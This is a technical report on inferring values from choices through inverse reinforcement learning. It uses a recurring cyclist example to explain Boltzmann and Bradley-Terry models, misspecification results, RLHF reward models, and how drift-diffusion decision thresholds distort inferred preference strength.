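# Inferring Values from Choices Made by Heuristics, Selective Attention or Sequential Sampling

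## How values are inferred from choices, and what the usual methods assume

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical statement of what counts as good, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score, while IRL starts from behaviour and infers the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the problem in 2000 for agents that behave optimally. Researchers have since applied IRL to animals, drivers and robots, and a closely related method is used to train chatbots on human judgements.

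All of these uses need a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how values lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people weigh every option fully and err only at random. People often choose in other ways, and when they do, it is unclear which conclusions about their values still hold.

### From a route to a reward function

A cyclist comes to the same fork every morning. The flat road takes 20 minutes and the hill road takes 15, and she takes the flat road. If she cares only about time and effort, and picks what is best for her, then she would rather ride for five extra minutes than climb the hill. One morning roadworks stretch the flat road to 30 minutes, and she takes the hill road. So she would rather climb than ride for 15 extra minutes. Her two choices imply that avoiding the climb is worth between 5 and 15 minutes to her, though she never stated a figure and may never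 have thought about one.

Researchers write such problems as Markov decision processes. A state is a situation the cyclist can be in, here the junction she is at and the condition of the roads. An action is something she can do in that state. The reward function gives each step a number, such as minus one for every minute and minus *h* for the climb. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action she takes or the probability of each action. Since each turn determines which turns are available later, the value of an action includes both its immediate reward and the rewards she can expect afterwards. The observer sees the policy, or a sample of trips, and tries to infer *h*.

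Real applications are much larger. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Even when an agent chooses optimally, more than one reward function fits its choices. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Rawat and Rust give a subtler example for agents who choose with some randomness. If the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, the fit is perfect whatever the true rewards are. The inference about the cyclist was possible because the observer assumed that only minutes and climbing count.

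### The Boltzmann model

Real cyclists are not consistent. If ours takes the hill on one ordinary morning in five, an observer who assumes strict optimality can only conclude that she is indifferent. Most current work therefore allows for noise. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three common behavioural models: optimality, the Boltzmann model, and a variant called maximal causal entropy, which also yields exponential choice probabilities. In the Boltzmann model the probability of an action *a* rises exponentially with its value *V*:

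P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / [sum of exp(β·V(b)) over all available actions b]

The constant β sets how consistent the choices are. At zero the agent picks at random, and as β grows the agent comes ever closer to always picking the best action. With only two options the formula reduces to

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(V(A) − V(B))))

so that only the difference in value counts. If β times the difference is 0, the agent picks A half the time; at 1 the figure is 73%, at 2 it is 88%.

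To use the model, an observer computes the probability of each observed action under a candidate reward function and multiplies these probabilities together. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) describes the Bayesian version, in which the observer combines that product with a prior over reward functions to get a probability for each candidate.

Suppose the cyclist takes the flat road on 80% of ordinary mornings, when it adds five minutes, and on 20% of mornings with roadworks, when it adds fifteen. The odds are four to one in favour of the flat road in the first case and four to one against it in the second. Avoiding the climb must then be worth ten minutes to her, and β is about 0.28 per minute. Her inconsistency is informative because how often she takes the road she values less shows how close the decision is.

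Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choice data identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. An observer can still infer that the climb is worth ten minutes to her, since both quantities scale together, but can't tell from her choices how much ten minutes matter to her. Similarly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an observer who guesses β wrong still recovers the right reward function, multiplied by a constant. In practice, a wrong guess can do more harm. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to set β in advance, and a bad setting can bias what the method learns or obscure the signal.

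### The same formula in AI training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is worth checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score *r*, so that

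P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It is the two-option Boltzmann model with β included as a factor in the scores, and it has the same limits. Adding a constant to every score does not change the predictions, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

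The formula also does not represent how the person reached the judgement. Someone who preferred the Ramaphosa answer may have known the right name, or may have liked the longer and more careful reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people label under time pressure and may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. A preference for confidence affects the scores in the same way as a preference for accuracy.

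### Where the formula comes from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and dropping mental states from the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, states the working principle of this approach, known as revealed preference, which is that a rational consumer must value any cheaper bundle of goods less than the bundle she chose. Economists mostly kept this inference but not Samuelson's definition. They were right to, at least for the purposes of this report, because if preference is defined as choice, no choice can misrepresent a preference.

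Random utility theory added noise to the model of choice. In Daniel McFadden's version, from the 1970s, a person assigns each option a utility made up of a part the observer can model and a part the observer cannot see, then picks the option with the highest total. If the unseen parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann model. John Rust extended this to sequences of choices in 1987, well before the term IRL was in use.

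On McFadden's account, a cyclist who takes the hill road on an ordinary morning has made no mistake but has a reason the observer missed, perhaps a friend on that road. Rawat and Rust point out that early Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as error in optimising. Both interpretations give identical probabilities for a single choice, so the data can't show whether that morning's climb expressed what she wanted.

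### Full weighing

The formula contains only the values of the options and β. The probability of an error depends only on how much value it loses, so small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. The sum in the denominator includes every available option, with everything that bears on its value already counted. The formula therefore describes someone who compares all the options on everything that matters to her, then picks with some random error. "Full weighing" here means that comparison. The formula leaves out the order in which she thought of the roads, how long she took, and what happened to catch her eye.

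Suppose there is also a flat, quick riverside path that the cyclist might well like best of all but has never noticed. She takes the flat road 200 times and never takes the path. Under the Boltzmann model, the best-fitting value for the path is infinitely low. Even if we allow for one trip along it, its estimated value is about nineteen minutes worse than the flat road's.

Economists have long known of a smaller flaw in the formula. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general form of such models from an axiom which, as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains, makes the odds between two options independent of the other options available. Within a year, Gerard Debreu replied that the axiom fails when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis gives a modern example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of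 one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct response 9%, even though the model is in substance choosing between only two responses.

Choices can follow the Boltzmann formula even when a person has not fully weighed the options. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that its exponential form can also arise when gathering information takes effort and a person gathers only as much as is worthwhile. In their general result, however, each option also carries a weight for how promising it looked beforehand, and an observer who leaves out that weight will mistake its effect for value. The usual formula can therefore still hold under some inattention, as long as the inattention does not favour particular options.

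Human errors are probably not just noise around an optimal choice. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such noise cannot account for the systematic ways in which people depart from the optimum. Rawat and Rust, who are otherwise optimistic about these methods, concede that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality. The standard model also assumes that, in a sequence of choices, the agent weighs the alternatives afresh at every step, but *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) observes that people demonstrating a task rarely make new decisions at every moment.

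### Four other ways to choose

In sequential sampling, a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it reaches a threshold, then decides. The drift-diffusion model is the standard version for two options. At the fork, the cyclist recalls last week's traffic, then the headwind, then her tired legs, until one road seems good enough to choose. When she is late, she decides on less evidence and more often takes the road she values less. If her share of flat-road mornings drops from 80% to 65% for this reason, while her values stay the same, an observer who keeps β at its old value will conclude that avoiding the climb is now worth about seven minutes to her instead of ten.

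Attention can also be selective. The riverside path was not in the cyclist's consideration set, the options she takes into account. People may also overlook a feature of an option they do consider. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard IRL implicitly assumes that people attend to features in the same way in every demonstration. If attention shifts from one comparison to the next, choices can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce them.

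A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The cyclist might take whichever road she took yesterday, or the first one she thinks of that will get her to work by nine. The second rule is an example of what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best. In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, which *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) describes, the chooser selects a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and then repeats this with another feature. An option can be dropped in the first round for lacking one feature, no matter how good it is otherwise.

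Someone who uses the affect heuristic judges an option by the good or bad feeling it evokes. The cyclist has felt uneasy about the hill road ever since a lorry passed too close to her there. Her unease biases her against that road every morning, so it does not average out as noise does. It may be a sound response to a dangerous road, and so belong among her values, or it may be left over from one bad day. The Boltzmann model treats it as value in both cases.

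### What an observer may want to know

How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. The least demanding aim is to predict similar choices. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed how a machine can learn a task from an expert whose reward function is unknown. Rawat and Rust stress that such imitation does not require identifying the expert's reward function. However, it is prone to fail when circumstances change. In an experiment Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot trained by imitation failed completely once two of its legs stopped working, while a method that had recovered a reward function let the robot develop a new way of crawling.

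An adviser needs to rank the options by how much the person values them, not just predict which one the person will choose. Skalse and Abate distinguish between identifying the best policy and ranking all the policies correctly. Two reward functions can agree on which policy is best but order the others differently, and that order matters when the best policy is unavailable.

A ranking does not show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, which we need to know to weigh her convenience against someone else's. Under the Boltzmann model, the evidence for strength is how often she makes errors, so anything else that changes her error rate distorts the estimate. Comparing people is even harder, because a strong preference with a low β can produce the same choices as a weak preference with a high β.

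The most demanding aim is to learn what the person would endorse on reflection. Tan and colleagues want preferences to reflect how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". The cyclist may dislike the climb exactly as much as ten extra minutes of travel, and still wish she took it more often because it is good for her heart.

Success at one aim does not guarantee success at the next. An observer who doesn't know about the cyclist's blind spot will predict perfectly that she stays off the riverside path, but will rank it last when she might rank it first. An observer who overlooks her hurry will rank the two roads correctly but misjudge how strongly she prefers one to the other. Evidence thresholds, selective attention, simple rules and feeling each cause errors in different parts of the inference, so each needs testing against all four aims.

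## When a wrong model of choice still gives the right values

An observer's behavioural model is always somewhat wrong. For the standard models, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless and which ruin the inference.

Write *f* for the behavioural model that the observer assumes and *g* for the process that really turns the person's values into choices. If her true reward function is R*, she behaves as g(R*). The observer believes in *f*, and so looks for a reward function R′ that would lead to the same behaviour under *f*:

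f(R′) = g(R*)

The observer's model is robust to this misspecification if R′ is equivalent to R* whatever her true values are. This standard is strict, since the model fails if the observer would get even one possible reward function wrong. It is lenient in assuming that the observer has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the wrong model and not from a small sample.

"Equivalent" can mean that R′ and R* agree on the best policies or, more strongly, that they rank all policies the same way, including policies that mix several actions.

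### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

For the weaker meaning, Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies if and only if, in every state, the true process gives every action a nonzero probability and the best action the highest probability.

Under the stronger meaning, the observer must recover the full ordering of policies. This is possible only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the observer's only error is in the consistency constant β. People with different values may have different constants, but each person's constant must be the same in every state. A cyclist who chooses carelessly on mornings with roadworks and carefully on other mornings breaks this condition.

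Suppose our cyclist can also take the tram. She likes the flat road best, and finds the tram worse by the equivalent of 2 minutes and the hill road worse by 10. The observer knows none of this and assumes, as before, a β of about 0.28 per minute. Here are four ways she might choose, with the values the observer would infer from each, in minutes relative to the flat road.

| How she chooses | Flat road | Tram | Hill road | Inferred value of tram | Inferred value of hill road |
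|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, half as consistent as assumed | 50% | 38% | 12% | −1 | −5 |
| Best route most often, the others in the right order | 60% | 25% | 15% | −3.2 | −5 |
| Best route most often, the others in the wrong order | 60% | 15% | 25% | −5 | −3.2 |
| Second-best route most often | 40% | 45% | 15% | +0.4 | −3.5 |

In the first row only β is wrong. The observer halves both gaps, and every comparison between routes or plans still comes out right.

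In the third row, the observer is right about the flat road and wrong about the rest. This may be because the hill road starts opposite her door and she drifts onto it when she isn't paying attention. If the flat road closes, an adviser who relies on the inferred values will send her over the hill, even though the tram would suit her better by eight minutes.

In the second row, the observer ranks the three routes correctly but still gives bad advice. Suppose roadworks will force her over the hill on four mornings in ten, and she is deciding whether to buy a season ticket for the tram. She would lose an average of 4 minutes a morning by cycling and 2 by taking the tram, so she should buy the ticket. The observer estimates these losses at 2 and 3.2 minutes, and advises against it. To rank plans like these, an observer needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between options, and can infer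 them from her choice frequencies only if those frequencies follow the formula the observer assumes.

In the last row even the weaker guarantee fails, and the observer names the wrong route as her favourite.

The weaker guarantee is of limited use. If the best action is also the most frequent one, anyone can find it by counting, without inferring a reward function. A reward function is useful when circumstances change, but the guarantee doesn't cover those cases. Skalse and Abate show that even an observer with a perfectly correct version of any standard model can't be sure of finding the optimal policy for an environment where actions have different consequences, or for a different rate of discounting the future.

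In the Boltzmann model, the "best" action is the one with the highest value if the person acts perfectly from then on. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who knows she sometimes misses connections may sensibly take the direct train on most days. But the faster route is best for a traveller who never misses one, so an observer using the Boltzmann model will misread her caution as a liking for direct trains.

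Other standard models tolerate less misspecification. An observer who assumes strict optimality has no protection against it. The maximal causal entropy model, which allows for future randomness in the person's behaviour, recovers the full ordering only if everything except its single constant is correct.

### Measuring how wrong an inferred reward is

A pass-or-fail test of reward functions can't distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, using one of a family of distance measures called STARC.

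Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because the size of the differences doesn't show whether the two functions rank policies the same way. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by a thousand makes the differences huge but leaves every policy's rank unchanged. If the rewards are tiny, flipping all their signs reverses every ranking, yet the differences stay tiny.

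STARC removes the changes that never affect the ordering of policies before it compares anything. There are three of them. One can multiply all rewards by a positive number. One can move reward earlier or later in time, with an adjustment for discounting that leaves every comparison as it was. And where an action has several possible outcomes, one can shift reward between them so that the average stays the same. The calculation picks the smallest reward function that one can reach by the second and third changes, scales it to length one, and calls the result s(R). The distance is then

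d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × [length of s(R₁) − s(R₂)]

A STARC distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, so two at that distance are about as unrelated as a random pair. The distance is small if and only if optimising one reward function in place of the other causes a small worst-case loss, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

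In the tram example, if we treat every morning as the same one-step choice, the four inferred reward functions lie at distances of 0, 0.24, 0.58 and 0.14 from the true one. In the last row the observer gets the person's favourite wrong, but the distance is fairly small because the tram is only two minutes worse than the flat road. In the third row the observer gets her favourite right, but the distance is about four times as large. An observer who correctly identifies the best option may therefore still be far from the person's values as a whole.

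### Small errors with large effects

Using this distance, Skalse and Abate find that small errors in the behavioural model don't generally mean small errors in the inferred values.

Skalse and Abate first prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to all deviations between the person's behaviour and what the model predicts, however small those deviations are. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards always lead to only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models.

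The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent. Someone who prefers the flat road by one second takes it just over half the time, and someone who prefers the hill road by one second takes the flat road just under half the time. They behave almost identically but rank the roads in opposite order, so a small disturbance can make one person's choices look like the other's.

In the longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate concede that the proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which might seem unlikely. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size would not remove the problem, because a reward function can be large while hardly any of it affects the choice, as when both roads take the cyclist an hour, give or take a second. Requiring a minimum difference in reward between the options would rule out this example.

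The result matters more than that, because near-random behaviour can also come from a person with strong preferences and a low β, and for her a reversed ranking is a serious mistake.

The second group of results concerns two inputs the observer must supply along with the formula. One is the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step she has to wait for it. The other is the transition model, which states how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is even slightly wrong, the observer cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, so the inferred reward function may be nearly unrelated to the true one.

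Suppose the cyclist can stop at a friend's house on her way home, and the stop is worth 5 to her. Her discount factor is 0.95 per step. A second cyclist has the same values, except that arriving at the friend's house gives her an extra 950 and leaving it costs her an extra 1,000. A loss of 1,000 one step ahead counts as 950, so the two extras cancel exactly. She therefore behaves just like the first cyclist, and we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of data.

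If an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.96, the extras no longer cancel. The loss counts as 960, so the extras together are worth −10 and the second cyclist's stop is worth −5 instead of 5. The best choice under one reward function is now the worse choice under the other, so whichever one the observer infers will be wrong for some possible cyclist. If the extras are large enough, this disagreement outweighs everything else and the distance between the two reward functions approaches 1. A single inferred reward function then can't be closer than about 0.5 to both, which explains the figure in the theorem.

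Wrong beliefs about consequences work in the same way. Suppose a cyclist thinks a road is icy on half of all mornings. A gain of 100 on dry mornings and a loss of 100 on icy ones cancel out for her, but an observer who thinks the road is dry on 60% of mornings counts them as a net gain of 20 on average. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which a walker slips diagonally on two moves out of three. They construct two reward functions that both amount to a reward for going right when the ground is slippery but are exact opposites when it isn't.

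Observers seldom know discount factors or beliefs precisely. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, and designers of learning systems often pick a discount factor for convenience.

Still, these are worst cases. The second cyclist has enormous rewards that cancel almost perfectly, and few people can be like her. But the theorems show that behaviour alone doesn't rule her out, so the observer has to do so by assumption.

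### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, framed the same question differently and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They describe a reward function by a set of parameters and measure the observer's error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the behavioural model's error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the action a person takes and the probability that the observer's model gives it. The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

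Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, an observer can infer the wrong values even with a nearly correct model of choice. For any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts and whose most likely actions are the ones observed. Yet the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half of the largest possible value. They do this by giving the person an exaggerated preference for a very narrow range of actions around the ones the observer recorded. Because the range is so narrow, the preference barely changes how far the person's behavior diverges from the model. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to worry about in practice, and that seems right, because a real bias doesn't depend on which actions an observer will record.

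Their main result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The constant *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as *c* specifies. So if an action has become less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch back to vanilla.

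With plenty of data, the bound follows from comparing how well the inferred and true reward functions fit the choices. Under the observer's model, the inferred reward function fits at least as well as the true one, because the observer chose it for its fit. On average, no model can fit the choices better than the process that produced them, and the true reward function under the observer's model fits worse than that process by exactly the divergence. The two reward functions therefore differ in fit by at most the divergence. If the divergence is small and fit worsens sharply away from the inferred reward function, the true one must be close to it.

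So better models of people lead to better inferences, as long as the condition holds. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

Skalse and Abate have three objections. The first is that the distance between parameters has the faults described above, because two reward functions can be close together and still order policies in opposite ways. The second is that Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. The third is that strong log-concavity is opaque, and nobody has shown that it holds in typical cases. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid. As the reward parameter rises from 0 to 10, going up is the best move at first, stops being best between 4 and 6, and then becomes best again.

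The second and third objections are connected. If two reward functions lead to identical behaviour, strong log-concavity can't hold, because under the reward function halfway between them every action would have to be more probable than under either one, and the probabilities would add up to more than one. The two cyclists at the friend's house have such a pair of reward functions. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate issue from misspecification. The detour example suggests that the two are hard to separate, since a slightly wrong discount factor caused the error there through two reward functions that always produce the same behaviour.

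Hong and colleagues also derive limits for specific biases. When a person's discount factor differs from the one the observer assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference. The multiplier can be very large, so this result conflicts with Skalse and Abate less than it seems to. In their experimental gridworlds, which had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an observer who assumed 0.97 would get an upper limit of 500 on the divergence. The parameter in those experiments ranged from 1 to 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9, and the limit is no help there unless *c* is very large.

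The experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, simulated people headed for a goal past lava and a smaller, nearer reward, and either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, without sudden jumps. The researchers found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also collected Lunar Lander data from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into the observer's model, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

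In each of these experiments the observer had to infer only one number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the pad, so there could not be several large rewards that cancel out. Also, a model that moves towards the players' recorded behaviour ends up exactly right, whereas an observer's theory of people can improve and still be mistaken.

### Limiting which rewards are possible

Much of the disagreement depends on which reward functions the observer considers. Skalse and Abate show that restricting these functions hardly changes which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates, but can remove the negative results about discounting and consequences. For example, if only one step in the problem carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so a mistake about it doesn't change that conclusion.

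The original inference about the cyclist was of this restricted kind, because the only unknown was how much the cyclist disliked the climb. It excluded huge secret rewards for visiting friends from the start.

This approach requires the true reward function to be among those the observer allows. If the cyclist also enjoys the view from the top, an observer who considers only minutes and climbing will conclude that she minds the climb less than she does. The error then comes from a misspecified set of reward functions instead of a misspecified model of choice. The requirement can also be probabilistic. If there is a 95% chance that the true reward function belongs to some limited set, and the observer's model is robust within that set, then an observer who picks from the set gets a good answer with at least 95% probability. Ordinary knowledge about people can supply such a set, and in practice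 any successful inference probably depends mostly on that knowledge.

### How bad the errors are in simulations

Worst-case theorems and average-case bounds don't show what happens with common human biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality*. They used simulated people because nobody knows real people's true reward functions, which are needed to check the inferred ones.

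The researchers began with value iteration, a standard method for calculating the value of each situation from the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. They then altered one part of the calculation at a time to create eight kinds of imperfect planner. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, some misjudged how much control they had, and one kind was the Boltzmann chooser. The researchers could adjust the strength of each bias.

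The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each at one of four possible levels, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. An observer watched the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 moves and computed the exact Bayesian probability of each candidate. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is low if the true candidate gets a high probability and rises steeply if a wrong one gets nearly all the probability.

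When the observer treated a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser, the results were poor, and could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. An observer with the wrong model learns too little from the data and also becomes sure of something false.

In one of their gridworlds, for example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further off. The simulated person plans at most four moves ahead, too few to reach the larger reward, so she heads for the small one. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one. As in the last row of the tram table, the person's most frequent action isn't her best one.

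An observer who knew the right kind of bias but not its strength in many cases inferred a person's rewards more accurately than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. With short-sightedness, even assuming the wrong variety helped. When a person planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, an observer who thought she discounted the future heavily still inferred her rewards more accurately than one who assumed she was a Boltzmann chooser. These results support the practical side of Hong and colleagues' optimism better than their bound does, because the improved models were still wrong.

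Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knew a planner's exact bias often learned more from that planner than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 moves to observe, this was true of seven of the eight kinds of biased planner for at least one setting of the bias. The exception was a planner modelled on prospect theory, who feels gains and losses less than proportionally to their size and can weigh losses more heavily than gains. A strongly optimistic planner was the most informative.

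A driving simulation shows why bad planning can reveal more about a driver's values than good planning. The driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to infer which of four reward functions she had, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars under all four reward functions. The observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from blind guessing, so her driving revealed almost nothing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged if she didn't. The observer's log loss was then 0.690, about what it would be after narrowing the four candidates to two.

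This result concerns what an ideally informed observer could learn. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, an observer needs a precise model of the bias to gain from it. They also compared the rational planner with the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference harder. Still, the result undermines the idea that irrational behaviour is simply a degraded record of what someone values.

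### A test to apply to any process of choice

However a person chooses, an observer who relies on the Boltzmann model first needs to know whether she picks her best option most often in every kind of situation the observer draws on, not just on average. If she does, the observer can identify her best options, but may get the order of the others and the differences in value between options wrong. Otherwise, more data of the same kind won't help.

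The cyclist who decides in a hurry passes as long as she still takes the flat road on more than half of ordinary mornings. The cyclist who has never noticed the riverside path fails if that path would suit her best, because she can't choose an option she doesn't consider.

Choices alone can't show whether someone passes the test, because it compares what she does most often with what is best for her. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that looking for the simplest combination of values and decision process that fits the behaviour is also inadequate. The evidence has to come from outside the choices, for instance from experiments in which researchers set the value of each option themselves, or ask people to rate the options one at a time before choosing between them.

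## Choices made by accumulating noisy evidence

When a person chooses between two options by sequential sampling, gathering evidence until she has enough to decide, her choices can follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will then rank the options correctly. The strength of her preference is harder to infer, because β depends on how much evidence she waits for, which varies with the situation.

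### From memory to snacks

The drift-diffusion model comes from research on memory. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, Ratcliff (1978) wanted to explain how people judge whether a word was on a list they had studied. He suggested thinking of the person as comparing the word with a remembered item feature by feature. A counter goes up by one for each feature that matches and down by one for each that doesn't. The person judges the two to be the same if the counter reaches an upper limit, and different if it falls to zero. Two comparisons with the same overall similarity can take different amounts of time, and even end differently, depending on which features are compared first.

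In the mathematical version, Ratcliff replaced the counter with a quantity that changes continuously. Its average rate of change, called the drift, equals the resemblance between the word and the remembered item.

A choice between goods may work in a similar way. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, suggest that someone choosing between two snacks picks out features of each, recalls how much she likes those features, and adds up the results. The snacks don't change while she looks at them, so the noise comes from her own sampling.

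In the model for two options, A and B, the evidence starts at zero. Over each short interval, it changes by the drift *m* times the interval's length, plus random noise. We can choose units in which the noise has a variance of one per unit of time. She chooses A if the evidence reaches the threshold at *a*, and B if it reaches the threshold at −*a*. For choices between goods, researchers usually assume that the drift is proportional to how much more she values A than B. Here it equals that difference.

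### Why the choices follow the Boltzmann formula

These assumptions lead to two formulas, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives for exactly this version of the model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

mean decision time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

Here tanh(*am*) is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. If the options are equally good, *m* is zero and the mean time is *a*².

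The first formula comes from pairing each path of the evidence that ends at A's threshold with its mirror image, which ends at B's. With a drift of *m*, the path to A is exp(2am) times as likely as its mirror image, whatever its shape or duration, so the odds of A over B are also exp(2am). The second formula follows because the evidence grows by *m* per unit of time on average. When she stops, the evidence is at *a* or −*a* and averages *a* × tanh(am). Dividing this average by *m* gives the average time.

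The first formula is the two-option Boltzmann model with β equal to 2*a*, so Skalse and Abate's result about β applies. If she keeps the same threshold in every situation, an observer who guesses it wrong will misestimate all her values by the same factor but still rank them correctly.

The trouble starts when the threshold changes. In the table below, the observer always assumes a threshold of 1.

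| True difference in value | True threshold | Picks the better option | Mean decision time | Difference the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.0 |

When she doubles her threshold, she takes more than three times as long and picks the better option more often. The observer concludes that her preference is twice as strong, though her values haven't changed. Her choices in the second and third rows are identical, so the observer couldn't use any number of them to distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a hasty person with a strong one. The observer could distinguish them by their decision times, which differ by a factor of four.

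### What moves the threshold

Milosavljevic and colleagues studied how time pressure affects real choices between foods. Eight students at the California Institute of Technology, who had not eaten for three hours, rated 50 snacks by how much they would like to eat them. They then made about 750 choices between pairs of snacks in each of two sessions, and at the end had to eat what they had chosen on one randomly selected trial. In one session the researchers told them to choose only when they were sure, and in the other to choose as fast as possible. The hurried choices took 426 milliseconds on average instead of 574, and agreed with the students' ratings 76% of the time instead of 83%.

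The researchers fitted a version of the model to each student. Under time pressure, the estimated threshold fell for all eight, by 15% to 76%. The rate at which a difference in ratings turned into drift hardly changed on average. The students apparently liked the snacks as much as before but chose on less evidence. An observer who held β fixed would have concluded that they cared less about what they ate.

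The same applies to the hurried cyclist. If her values haven't changed, her threshold must fall to about 45% of its usual level for her to take the flat road on 65% of mornings instead of 80%. She then decides in less than a quarter of her usual time.

People can also change their thresholds at will. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in their review *Diffusion Decision Model*, note that people do this within one or two trials when an experimenter asks them to be faster or more careful. Some people also have consistently higher thresholds than others. Older adults respond more slowly than younger ones in many laboratory tasks, and researchers who fit the model often find that older adults' evidence is just as good but they require more of it. If older adults are as cautious when choosing between goods as they are in these tasks, their choices will be more consistent than those of younger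 people with the same values, and an observer using the Boltzmann model will infer that they have stronger preferences.

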